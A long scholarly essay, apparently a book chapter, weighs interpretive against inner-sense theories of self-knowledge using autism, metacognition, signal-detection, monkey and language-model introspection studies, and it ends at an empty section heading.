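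Nicholson and colleagues conclude that people can bet well by following a feeling of ease or difficulty, without thinking about their own minds, whereas the question about confidence requires the same capacity as mindreading. The scoring makes both tasks harder to interpret, because the answers measure caution as well as confidence. A child who is 60 per cent sure gains 6 points on average by saying yes and only 2 by saying no, and yes earns more points on average whenever a choice is more likely right than wrong. Someone who cared only about points would therefore say no only if she thought she had just clicked on the wrong patch. Caution can't easily explain the difference between the two tasks, however, because the scoring was the same in both.

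Autism might also damage self-knowledge and mindreading separately, or damage self-knowledge first and mindreading as a result. To rule out separate damage, the researchers tried to interfere with mindreading in healthy adults, mostly students. While judging patches and their own confidence, some also listened to short phrases and chose a word for the speaker's state of mind. In a later experiment, others only had to say whether the speaker was a man or a woman, and heard either the same phrases or neutral recordings with the words in reverse order.

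The table gives the averages for each group and, in its fourth column, average meta-*d*′ divided by average *d*′.

| Second task | *d*′ | Meta-*d*′ | Ratio of the averages | Average of individual ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
| Judging the speaker's state of mind | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Judging the speaker's sex, ordinary phrases | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
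| Judging the speaker's sex, reversed phrases | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.73 |

Nicholson and colleagues compared the individual ratios and found that only the mindreading task significantly reduced them. But an individual ratio becomes extreme when someone can barely tell the patches apart, and in the mindreading group the ratios had a standard deviation of almost 4. The figures in the other columns are steadier, and they show that judging a speaker's sex from ordinary phrases did as much harm as judging her state of mind. The researchers had anticipated that people might interpret ordinary phrases automatically, which would explain this. A simpler possibility is that any demanding listening task interferes with judging one's confidence, and reversed phrases without emotion interfere less. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing between emotion words may be harder than telling men from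 women.

Across individuals, the two abilities were only weakly connected. Accuracy about confidence correlated with descriptions of the triangle films at 0.24 among the children and 0.26 among the adults, and both correlations were significant only on one-tailed tests. It did not correlate with reading emotions from photographs of eyes. A correlation of 0.26 means the two scores share about 7 per cent of their variance, though noisy tests would hide a closer connection. Nicholson and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 90 people to detect a correlation of that size reliably, but their two groups had 50 and 40.

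Other studies of autism have produced conflicting results. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found that autistic adults judged their confidence less accurately than others but were just as good at opting out of difficult trials. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) found that autistic adults who bet on their answers were as accurate as a comparison group, but slower. Students and members of the public with more autistic traits were less accurate.

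*Beyond Theory of Mind*, a 2026 review, describes a result closer to what Nichols and Stich would predict. Amodeo and colleagues compared 30 autistic adolescents with 26 others and found that the autistic group was worse at interpreting animated triangles but not significantly worse at judging what they themselves knew. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (2025) surveys a wider range of tasks and reports that autistic adults were typically as good as others at predicting what they would remember, but worse at remembering whether they had seen something or imagined it. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive and notes that some studies have found better metacognition in autism. These mixed results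 don't establish the dissociation that Nichols and Stich claim, nor do they strongly support a single mechanism.

Experiments with other methods have found differences between judging oneself and judging others. In *Influences of heart rate feedback and autistic traits on affective mindreading* (2024), people gambling alongside a partner received feedback of an accelerated heart rate. They used it to judge how the partner felt but probably not how they themselves felt. This is weaker evidence against Carruthers than it seems, because he thinks people introspect their feelings. A brain-stimulation study, *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* (2025), implicated a region at the front of the brain in judgements of confidence, but found no evidence that the region helps people work out someone else's false belief about where a ball is.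 The region might belong to a separate mechanism for self-knowledge, or it might only supply evidence that the mindreading system then interprets.

Even perfect evidence that we use the same mechanism to attribute mental states to ourselves and to others would not settle whether self-knowledge is interpretive. If that mechanism receives information about its owner by a private route, damaging it will impair both abilities, and so will a second task that occupies it. Carruthers's theory has the same consequences, so to decide between the two views we would have to know what information the mechanism receives.

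### Damage that nobody would notice

In 2010, Engelbert and Carruthers argued against inner sense using evidence from patients. If people had a monitor for each type of mental state, or one monitor with a channel for each, injury should sometimes destroy one monitor or channel and leave the rest. Some patients should then be able to tell what they believe but not what they want, or what they see but not what they hear, yet no such patients seem to exist.

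Roche replies that this assumes people have no other way of attributing mental states to themselves. Experiments like the one with the swan show that they have one, and most recent defenders of inner sense accept that people sometimes interpret themselves. If Jim lost his monitor for desires, he could still work out what he wanted from what he did and where he was, just as he works out what Pam wants.

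Jim would usually be right. Roche points out that mindreading is fairly reliable in ordinary life, and that experimenters have to arrange misleading situations to make it fail. Jim would probably make more mistakes than before, but his friends would seldom notice, because people rarely question what someone says about his own state of mind. Some of his mistaken judgements would also become true. If he wrongly concluded that he intended to go for a walk, he might then form the intention and go. And if he were like the split-brain patients, he wouldn't feel that he was interpreting himself.

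So the absence of people with an obvious loss of self-knowledge is weak evidence against inner sense. Roche's argument also counts against using schizophrenia as evidence for inner sense, because he expects damage to inner sense to be subtle when mindreading is intact, and the passivity experiences of schizophrenia are not subtle.

One objection is that mindreading may itself depend on inner sense. On Goldman's theory, I understand what someone has decided partly by imagining myself in her position and using inner sense to detect what I would decide. Damage to inner sense would then impair my understanding of others too. Roche answers that I would first need a way to think up plausible explanations of her behaviour, and that this ability would survive the damage. It would, but choosing among those explanations without testing them should lead to more mistakes. On Goldman's theory, then, damage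 to inner sense might impair both self-knowledge and mindreading, and Carruthers would expect the same result from damage to mindreading.

Roche's reply protects inner sense, but the better the back-up method is, the less obvious it is why people would have evolved a monitor as well. The reply also applies only to people who are good at mindreading. The loss of a monitor would be conspicuous in people who find others very hard to understand, so researchers could look among them for someone who knows what she believes but not what she wants. Damage to a monitor might also show up in experiments that give people misleading evidence. A person without a monitor for intentions should claim more credit than others do for stopping a cursor that somebody else has stopped.

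### Thoughts without words or images

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies everyday thinking by giving people a beeper that sounds at random times. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer questions them about it in detail, usually within a day. The method avoids two weaknesses of the experiments on stockings and faces, because it doesn't ask people to explain a choice and they make their notes almost immediately.

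Many people report what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, a definite thought without any words, images or other symbols. Hurlburt and Sarah Akhter (2008) describe a woman, Abigail, who was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck. She was sure what she was wondering, but she wasn't saying it to herself or picturing either vehicle. Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found unsymbolised thinking in about a fifth of the samples they collected from 30 students.

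If these reports are right, people sometimes know their thoughts without the sensory evidence that Carruthers says they need. He answers that their circumstances can supply that evidence. A shopper who hears the beep while looking from one brand of coffee to another can conclude that she was wondering which to buy, and so could anyone watching her. Carruthers can accept that she was wondering and deny only that she knew it directly. The beep itself may have prompted her interpretation.

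This explanation works better for the shopper than for Abigail. An onlooker who knew about her lift might guess that she was thinking about it, but would be much less likely to guess that she was wondering about the truck. Abigail had more evidence than an onlooker, including whatever she had been thinking about a minute earlier. She might also have pictured the truck and forgotten the image at once, but Carruthers can't say that about every such report.

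Hurlburt, Happé and Frith also gave the beeper to three adults with Asperger syndrome in 1994. All three could describe their inner experience, which Nichols and Stich count as evidence that self-awareness survives in autism. But they described mainly or only visual images, which Carruthers agrees people introspect. The study would be stronger evidence against him if the participants had reported many beliefs and decisions without images.

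Researchers could test Carruthers's explanation by filming people's surroundings and asking observers, who also know what each person had just been thinking about, to guess the thought at the beep. If the observers did well with the shoppers and badly with people like Abigail, circumstances would explain only some of the reports. The researchers would still need to find out whether the remaining reports were true.

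A laboratory version could check that. In an experiment by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2007), people secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers that would appear a few seconds later, and the researchers used brain scans to identify the decision correctly about 70 per cent of the time. In the new version, a beep could interrupt the wait, while the person repeated a syllable aloud to make inner speech difficult. Nothing in the scanner would suggest adding rather than subtracting. If people who reported no words or images were always right about their decision, their reports would match the scans about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if they were guessing.

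## How people judge their own confidence and memory

A judgement such as "I'm fairly sure" is easier to study than a report of a wish or a decision, because an experimenter can check how often people are right when they make it. Psychologists have also proposed exact computations that could produce these judgements. Because the equations specify what information each computation uses, we can ask whether it is a form of self-interpretation.

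### Cues to memory

Someone who can't think of the capital of Australia may still feel sure that she knows it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. A judgement of learning is a prediction about what one will remember, as when a student studying word pairs estimates how likely she is to remember each one in a test.

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, argues that people judge their memory from cues that arise while they are trying to learn or remember, not by sensing the stored memory itself. A feeling of knowing may depend on how easily fragments of the answer, such as a first letter, come to mind. Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) cite evidence that judgements of learning depend on how easily people take in an item and retrieve it while studying. In *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, Koriat and Bjork (2005) point out that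 these cues can mislead learners, who have information in front of them during study that will be missing in the test. The pair "cheese–cheddar", for instance, looks easy when both words are on the screen, but "cheese" alone may bring to mind many other things.

Whether a cue is a signal from the memory or evidence about it depends on how the person uses it. Suppose the letter C comes to mind quickly, and this speed directly causes the feeling of knowing. The process then works like Jim's first monitor, with the speed as its signal. But suppose she notices that she is straining to remember and concludes that she can't know the answer very well. The feeling of strain is a different mental state from the memory, so by Carruthers's definition she is interpreting herself. (Judgements of learning are marginal cases anyway, because they are predictions and introspection concerns the present.)

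Study time is a particularly useful cue to investigate because other people can observe it too. When learners choose how long to spend on each item, they give lower estimates of how well they will remember the items they studied longer. Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues (2009) found this even in nine-year-olds, although much younger children already believe that trying harder helps people remember. On Koriat's explanation, learners spend as long as an item needs and realise from the time or effort that it was difficult, rather than first judging it difficult and then deciding to give it more time.

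Learners can also spend longer on an item for other reasons, such as when it is worth more points. Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014), in *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, led learners to attribute differences in study time either to the items or to their own goals, and found that the learners' estimates depended on which explanation they accepted. A learner whose estimate depends on why she thinks she took ten seconds is treating that time as evidence, much as she would if she were watching someone else. The experimenters had drawn learners' attention to why they took so long, however, so the result doesn't show that learners normally ask themselves this.

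### Judging one's own learning and someone else's

If people judge their own learning from their study time, they might judge other people's the same way. Koriat and Ackerman (2010), in *Metacognition and mindreading*, asked 40 students to do both. In one task, the students learned word pairs at their own pace and estimated their chances of remembering each pair. In the other, they watched a video of a student at a laptop, whose screen they couldn't see, and estimated her chances. The researchers edited the video so that she appeared to spend either five or ten seconds on each pair. Half the students began with their own learning and half with the video.

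Students who judged their own learning first gave average estimates of 75 per cent for the pairs they had studied for less time and 54 per cent for those they had studied for longer. Students who watched the video first gave 58 per cent for the short times and 53 per cent for the long ones, not a significant difference. But students who watched the video after judging their own learning gave 70 per cent for the short times and 53 per cent for the long ones. They had apparently learned to treat a long study time as a sign of poorer learning.

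Koriat and Ackerman conclude that different processes may underlie the two kinds of judgement. But the comparison between them is not very well controlled. Half the pairs were easy and half were hard, so a hard pair could have both lengthened a student's study time and lowered her estimate, without her using the time as a cue. Nearly all the students said they had judged their own learning by how closely the words were related. The students' own study times also differed more than those in the video, averaging about 6 seconds for the shorter half and 16 for the longer.

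A second experiment met part of this objection by pairing words at random and letting viewers see the pairs. The difference in people's estimates of their own learning fell from 21 points to about 10. Viewers who began with the video still didn't give lower estimates for longer times, and those who had already judged their own learning gave estimates only 4 points lower, which was not a significant difference.

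The effect of order in the first experiment is more informative, because students responded differently to the same video. In a third experiment, students studied the pairs at their own pace as before but were not asked to estimate their own chances. When they then watched the video of the woman studying, her study time made no significant difference to their estimates of her chances. Koriat and Ackerman suggest that the earlier students had noticed a pattern in their own answers while making estimates for themselves, then applied it as a rule to the woman.

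Carruthers can explain most of this. A learner who feels the effort of memorising a pair has better evidence than a viewer who only sees the seconds pass, so the same mindreading system could produce different judgements in the two tasks. The order effect doesn't require a special faculty for knowing one's own mind, since someone can learn a fact about memory from her own case and apply it to others without one. It may still look more favourable to Goldman, who thinks we understand others through ourselves.

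Other findings fit Goldman's view better. Koriat and Ackerman describe research by Kelley and Jacoby in which people predicted how hard others would find anagrams. Their predictions were quite accurate if they had tried to solve the anagrams themselves, and much worse if they had seen the solutions. They seem to have used their own difficulty as a guide to other people's. In other experiments, observers used how long someone took to respond to judge whether she felt she knew the answer. They read a slow answer as a sign of doubt, but a slow "don't know" as a sign that she felt she almost knew. Both judgements matched the responders' own reports.

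### Using one's own choice as evidence

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw (2017) propose a computation for confidence that makes the comparison with other people explicit. They argue that a person's confidence in a choice is often based on slightly different information from the choice itself. For example, some of the original information may fade, or new information may arrive after the choice.

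Suppose Jim has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting right or left. Let *d* be +1 if it is drifting right and −1 if it is drifting left. His brain receives a noisy sample of *d*, and he chooses right if the sample is positive and left if it is negative. His confidence depends on another noisy sample, *x*, which may be correlated with the first. If *a* is his choice, the model calculates the probability of each direction by

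P(*d* | *x*, *a*) ∝ P(*d* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *d*).

The first factor is the probability of a direction given *x* alone. The second is the probability that Jim would have made his choice if the dots were drifting in that direction. The model calculates this second probability by taking into account every value that the sample behind his choice could have had. His confidence is the resulting probability of the direction he chose.

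Suppose the directions are equally likely, both samples have a standard deviation of 1 around the true value, and they are uncorrelated. The confidence sample is 0.2, which favours right only slightly. The odds that the dots are drifting right are e^0.4, or about 1.49 to 1, which is a probability of 0.60.

Now suppose Jim has chosen right. The sample behind his choice is positive 84 per cent of the time when the dots drift right and 16 per cent of the time when they drift left, so he is 5.3 times as likely to choose right when they drift right. His choice therefore raises the odds that the dots drift right from 1.49 to 1.49 × 5.3, or about 7.9 to 1, which makes him 89 per cent confident. If he had chosen left, he would have been 78 per cent confident in that, even though the confidence sample slightly favours right. He would have thought that choice was probably a mistake only if the confidence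 sample had exceeded about 0.83.

The calculation also relies on an assumption about how reliable Jim's choices are. If he wrongly believed that the sample behind them had a standard deviation of 2, his confidence that he had chosen correctly would be only 0.77. Fleming and Daw show that such errors could produce many familiar patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence. Like the visual system's assumption about light, an assumption about reliability doesn't by itself make the process interpretive.

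### Is the model interpretive?

Jim's choice is part of his recent behaviour, so the model counts as interpretive on a literal reading of Carruthers's definition. The model has the same structure as the monitor that combined a signal with information about whether Jim had pushed away his mug.

The model also seems to fail the other condition for introspection, that we learn about our own minds in a fundamentally different way from how we learn about other people's. Fleming and Daw introduce the model with an example of two people, one who makes a choice and another who sees the same display and judges whether the choice was right. They call judging oneself "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor". The main difference is that two samples in one brain will probably be more closely correlated than samples in two brains.

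The correlation determines how much the choice matters. In the worked case, Jim's confidence in choosing right falls from 0.89 to 0.75 if the correlation is 0.6, and to 0.66 if it is 0.9. If the two samples are identical, his confidence is 0.60, because the choice adds nothing to what the confidence sample contains. The less alike the samples are, the closer the process is to the interpretive end of Petty and Briñol's continuum.

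Fleming and Daw specify what the brain calculates but not which mechanism calculates it, so their account doesn't show that confidence is mindreading turned on oneself. Jim's brain might get the information about his choice from a copy of the command to his finger, which no onlooker could use, and combine it with the confidence sample in a circuit that plays no part in understanding Pam. Citing Carruthers, Fleming and Daw suggest that brain networks for understanding others may also contribute to metacognition, but they leave this for future research. Nicholson and colleagues' attempts to interfere with mindreading were one test of this idea, but the results were ambiguous.

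It is also doubtful that the judgement in the model is about Jim's mind at all. Since he knows which direction he chose, the probability that he was right is the probability that the dots were drifting that way. He can use his choice as evidence about the dots, just as he could use the opinion of a colleague who had seen the display. The model does estimate the hidden sample behind his choice, but that sample isn't a belief or a desire, and the final judgement needn't be about it. To conclude "I am confident", Jim needs a further step that the equation doesn't include, such as Byrne's world-to-mind inference.

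Some experiments support the idea that people's choices affect their confidence. Fleming and Daw discuss one by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. People who rated their confidence after choosing were better at distinguishing their correct answers from their mistakes than people who rated it beforehand. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which access to information about the choice made confidence more accurate. The model also predicts lower confidence overall, but confidence was lower in only one of these two experiments.

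Varying the order of questions is an imperfect test, because people who rate their confidence after choosing may also have had longer to think. Fleming and his colleagues avoided this problem by applying magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Pulses that matched people's responses made them more confident, and pulses that conflicted with their responses made them less confident when they were correct, but neither affected accuracy. This is better evidence that information about one's own action contributes to confidence, although people may have responded to how smoothly the action went rather than to which action it was.

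### Reading confidence from the decision

In a simpler, first-order model, a single sample determines both Jim's choice and his confidence, so he doesn't use the choice as evidence. If the sample is 0.2, he chooses right and is 60 per cent confident. If it is 1.5, he is 95 per cent confident. This is inference without interpretation, because he relies only on the sample and general assumptions about noise.

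A model of this kind can reproduce much of what people do. As the dots become easier to see, people typically become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. Fleming and Daw show that a first-order model produces the same pattern without a separate check on its decisions. With very clear dots, a misleading sample is usually only slightly on the wrong side of zero, so a mistaken choice comes with low confidence.

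A first-order model can't explain why people sometimes realise at once that they have pressed the wrong button. The sample that made Jim choose right can't also make left more probable, so his confidence never falls below a half. For the same reason, confidence can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than the information behind the choices allows. Yet Fleming and Daw report that people often seem to exceed this limit. The comparison children in Nicholson and colleagues' study also seemed to exceed it when they answered the question about confidence.

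These findings don't require Jim to interpret himself, because new information may reach him after his choice. Suppose the first sample is 0.3, so he chooses right, and a second, independent sample is −0.9. Their sum is −0.6, which makes the probability that the dots are drifting right about 0.23. Jim can compare his choice with the direction he now thinks more likely and tell that he has probably made a mistake. He doesn't use the choice as evidence of the direction, because the sum already contains the information that led him to choose right. If he had forgotten some of that information, his choice would be useful evidence, just as a note saying "yes" can be useful to someone who has forgotten why she wrote it.

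So the ability to detect one's own mistakes isn't evidence of self-interpretation. Evidence would require showing that the choice itself affects confidence, and even then the effect may be small in easy tasks, where confidence draws on nearly the same information as the decision.

### Introspection as signal detection

Signal detection theory explains a perceptual judgement by how strongly a stimulus affects the observer and how strong that effect must be before she reports the stimulus. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Jorge Morales applies similar ideas to conscious experience. He proposes that when a person attends to an experience, it produces an internal response that tends to be stronger for more intense experiences. She judges that she has the experience if the response exceeds a threshold, called a criterion. The further the response is from the criterion, the more confident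 she is.

Suppose that these responses have a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 when a woman has no pain and 1 when she has a mild toothache. If her criterion is 0.5, she detects 69 per cent of her mild toothaches and reports pain 31 per cent of the time when she has none. Suppose she then remembers that she took a painkiller only an hour ago and that it usually takes several hours to remove the pain completely, so she lowers her criterion to 0. She detects 84 per cent of her mild toothaches, but reports pain half the time when she has none. A severe toothache might produce an average response of 3, in which case lowering her criterion from 1.5 to 1 would raise detection only from 93 to 98 per cent.

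The painkiller raises the same question as the threat in Albritton's icicle example: whether a judgement still counts as introspection when outside information affects it. On Morales's account, the information could change either the response itself or how strong a response the person requires to make the judgement. The painkiller changes only the strength required, whereas the threat might have changed either.

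Morales also describes a patient under local anaesthetic who hears the dentist's drill and reports intense pain before anything touches him. On Morales's explanation, the patient has no pain, but fear either amplifies his response or lowers his criterion. A critic could say that the fear caused pain. Morales accepts that people can have intense pain in a missing limb, so the lack of a nerve signal from the tooth doesn't prove that the patient feels nothing. The theory can account for false reports of pain, but this example doesn't show that the patient's report is false.

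On this theory, judging an experience takes more than having it, so brain damage could take away a person's ability to judge an experience they still have. Morales cites patients with damage to the front of the brain who saw simple displays normally but whose confidence matched their accuracy only about half as well as other people's. He uses this as evidence against Shoemaker's view that self-blindness is impossible. But the patients were far from completely self-blind, and they were judging their performance, not their experiences.

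Morales acknowledges that asking people how confident they are differs from asking how clearly they saw something, but thinks the difference hardly matters in practice because the two questions produce almost the same results. Fleming and Daw are more cautious. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can guess correctly about things they say they don't see, and may develop a hunch that a guess was right without any visual experience. If people use their own choices to judge their confidence, their confidence ratings can contain information that didn't come from the experience.

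Carruthers agrees that people introspect pains, images and perceptions, so he could accept most of Morales's theory, which concerns these states. Morales suggests that the theory might extend to thoughts and desires if they vary in intensity. A craving for tea plausibly does, but a settled belief may not, and if it doesn't, introspection as Morales describes it would have nothing to detect.

### Monkeys that decline to answer

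Monkeys may have metacognition without much mindreading. In a typical experiment, a monkey sees a box of dots and moves a cursor to classify it as dense or sparse. A correct answer earns food and a mistake brings a delay. A third option avoids the risk, and the monkey tends to choose it when the box is close to the boundary between dense and sparse. People in the same situation say they chose this option because they weren't sure. If the monkey knows that it is unsure, but it can't understand other minds, then self-knowledge can't depend on mindreading in the way Carruthers thinks.

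Carruthers answers that the monkey needs only beliefs and desires about the world. It weakly believes that the box is dense, wants food and wants to avoid the delay. These states can differ in strength, and together they can make the safe option more attractive even if the monkey has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

The first-order model shows that this could work. Let dense be +1 and sparse −1, with the same noise as before, and suppose that a correct answer earns the monkey one unit, a mistake loses it two and the safe option earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the monkey is more than two-thirds sure, so it should choose the safe option whenever its sample lies between about −0.35 and 0.35. It would do so on 17 per cent of trials, and its accuracy on the others would be 89 per cent, compared with 84 per cent if it had to answer every time. The monkey would decline when it was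 most likely to be wrong, although nothing in the calculation represents the monkey itself.

Defenders of animal metacognition accept that this kind of explanation works for some experiments, but object that Carruthers relies on the oldest ones. In later work, researchers delayed feedback so that monkeys couldn't learn which boxes led to a penalty. This counts against the idea that the monkeys had simply learned to avoid certain boxes, but not against the calculation above, which requires a monkey to know roughly how large the penalty for a mistake is but not to remember what happened with each box.

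Fleming and Daw discuss a study by Komura and colleagues that seems to separate a monkey's confidence from its decisions. When the researchers temporarily inactivated part of the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, monkeys declined to answer more often but told the displays apart just as well. The inactivation may have disrupted a separate confidence signal. It may instead have made the monkeys more cautious, which could produce the same result because, in signal detection theory, a change of criterion doesn't affect the ability to discriminate. Even if there is a separate signal, it might represent only how likely the display was to belong to one category.

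Memory tests are harder to explain by uncertainty about a display, because the animal has no display in front of it when it chooses. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose between a test on it and a less attractive reward. They chose before seeing the test, and they did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. Carruthers can reply that a weak memory could make the test less attractive without the monkey judging that its memory is weak, just as a weak memory might make Jim say "1066, I believe" without his judging that it is weak.

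## Tests of introspection in language models

Unlike a monkey, which can't say that it is unsure, a language model will describe its own workings in fluent prose when asked. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to calculate the probability of each possible next word. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The higher its temperature setting, the more often it picks improbable words; at a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable one.

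Language models learn from text that includes many people's descriptions of their own thinking, so a model can produce a convincing self-description that is unrelated to what happens inside it. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. The model's account mentioned brainstorming, picturing a herd on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, so at least that part imitated how human poets talk.

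Researchers have to decide which self-reports count as introspection and, like philosophers, they disagree about whether interpreting one's own behaviour is enough.

### Guessing a temperature from a sentence

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition "lightweight" because it does not require directness or special access. They deliberately allow introspection to consist of applying theory of mind to oneself, a process that Carruthers excludes from introspection.

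Comșa and Shanahan use temperature as their example of a state that a model can introspect. People have no such setting, so the model can't simply copy human self-reports, and users can change it for each conversation, so the model can't have learned its value in training. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and concluded that its temperature was low because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains for love and concluded that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan offered these as illustrations and acknowledged that the model was sometimes wrong, but they did not measure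 how often.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that the definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and says she has a fever, a causal process links the fever to her accurate report, but she hasn't introspected. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* similarly argues that the definition is plausible only if someone specifies which causal links are good enough.

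Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its process is more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. They call this privileged self-access. This criterion compares reliability, so it is close to what Byrne means by "privileged access", but many language model researchers use "privileged access" for what he calls "peculiar access".

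In the first study, four newer models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged their own temperature. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence. The researchers ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always judged its temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting.

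For the second study, Song and colleagues used the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or lower, or 1.5 or higher. They compared each model's original judgements with those it made when given the prompt and sentence afresh, and with those of the other models. None of these judgements were better than chance, and models were no better at judging themselves than at judging each other.

This result is stronger than Song and colleagues need, because a model that does no better than chance doesn't reliably satisfy the lightweight definition either, which requires accuracy. But the comparison between models would have been more informative if some of them had succeeded. Song and colleagues also used deliberately misleading prompts, and they tested different models from the ones Comșa and Shanahan had used, which were no longer available.

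The failure is still interesting because a model has better evidence of its temperature than the style of a sentence. Suppose that a model is choosing between two words, and at a temperature of 1 it would pick the first 80 per cent of the time. It would pick that word 94 per cent of the time at 0.5, and 72 per cent at 1.5. A model could therefore estimate its temperature by comparing the words it had picked with its own probabilities at a temperature of 1. This would work even after an instruction to be crazy, since the instruction changes those probabilities too. Another model trying to estimate the same temperature would have to rely on its own, somewhat different probabilities. The models in these studies seem not to have used this advantage, and to have judged their sentences as any reader might.

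Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could do the same reasoning in text that users never see, as many newer models do before answering. The evidence would then be private, like the inner speech that Carruthers thinks people interpret. Song and colleagues reply that hiding the text wouldn't help, because an outsider could still prompt the model for a sentence and judge the temperature from it.

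### Predicting one's own behaviour

Felix Binder and colleagues introduced a more general comparison in 2024, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes as the standard test. Researchers train two models on examples of the first model's behaviour, then have both predict what the first will do in new cases. Both have learned from the same evidence, so if the first predicts better, it presumably has information about itself that the second lacks.

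Binder and colleagues found such an advantage, although Comșa and Shanahan describe it as small and limited to short tasks. *Would this change your answer?* reports no advantage for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned to judge claims about how it would behave, but the other model judged the same claims just as well after training on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

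The test addresses the condition that introspection must differ from the way we learn about other minds. But a model could fail that condition and still predict its own behaviour better than a second model does. If it predicts what any model will do by working out what it would do itself, it will be most accurate about itself, even though it uses the same method for every model. Training the second model on the first one's behaviour makes this explanation less likely, but doesn't exclude it.

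A model could also have an advantage in predicting its own answers without detecting anything inside itself. If someone asks what it would say is the capital of Australia, it can work out the capital and give that as its prediction. Byrne's world-to-mind account would allow this to count as introspection, but the test would then not be evidence of an inner monitor.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did without the special training and compared ten models' predictions about themselves with other models' predictions about them. (In machine learning, π stands for a policy, the rule that determines how a system responds.) The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In one task they predicted a particular word in a reply they had yet to write, and in another they predicted what they would decide about a moral dilemma after reasoning about it. They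 also had to identify which of five versions of a question had produced a given reply, and to write clues to help a fresh copy of the same model guess a secret word.

Models were better on average at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (*p* = 0.021), but the size of the advantage is harder to judge. The paper's table of scores gives 64.2 per cent for self-prediction, while its scores for the ten models average 63.4 per cent. If each of those ten scores shows how well one model predicted all ten, which is the most natural reading, the advantage was less than one percentage point. The advantage was about 6 points for the dilemmas, but self-prediction was about 4 points worse at identifying questions.

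Naphade and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT 5.2 came closer to the decisions it reached after reasoning when asked to predict them immediately than when asked to decide immediately. They conclude that it has access to its own long-term behaviour. But in another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which they conjecture produces a more careful analysis. If so, the model may predict its decision better because the question makes it consider the dilemma more thoroughly, without having any extra information about itself.

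### Planting a thought

Another kind of test puts a known state into a model and checks whether the model reports it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published the best-known version, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in October 2025. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activations for other words, and used the difference as a pattern for the concept of bread. He told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

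Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Three of Lindsey's four conditions for introspective awareness are that the description is accurate, that it depends causally on the state it describes, and that this influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. The experiment addresses these three quite well. The model had to say whether it detected a thought before it had written anything about bread, so neither it nor anyone else reading the conversation could have inferred the injection from its words. Byrne would call this peculiar access.

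The fourth condition is that the model must represent the state as its own, not merely put it into words. If someone stimulated the part of a model that makes it produce the word "love", it might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything. Asking the model whether it has an unexpected thought makes this less likely, but Lindsey accepts that the evidence for the fourth condition is only indirect. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the model detects the pattern in isolation or notices that it doesn't fit the rest of the conversation. The latter looks more like using one state to interpret another.

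Claude sometimes also described emotional reactions to the injection. Lindsey warns that these details may be invented, like the elephant poet's reading aloud. A successful trial shows that an internal change caused an accurate answer, but not that the model was conscious of anything. Comșa and Shanahan also set aside the question of experience, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) explicitly studies introspection only in a functional sense.

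### Reports that bypass the state

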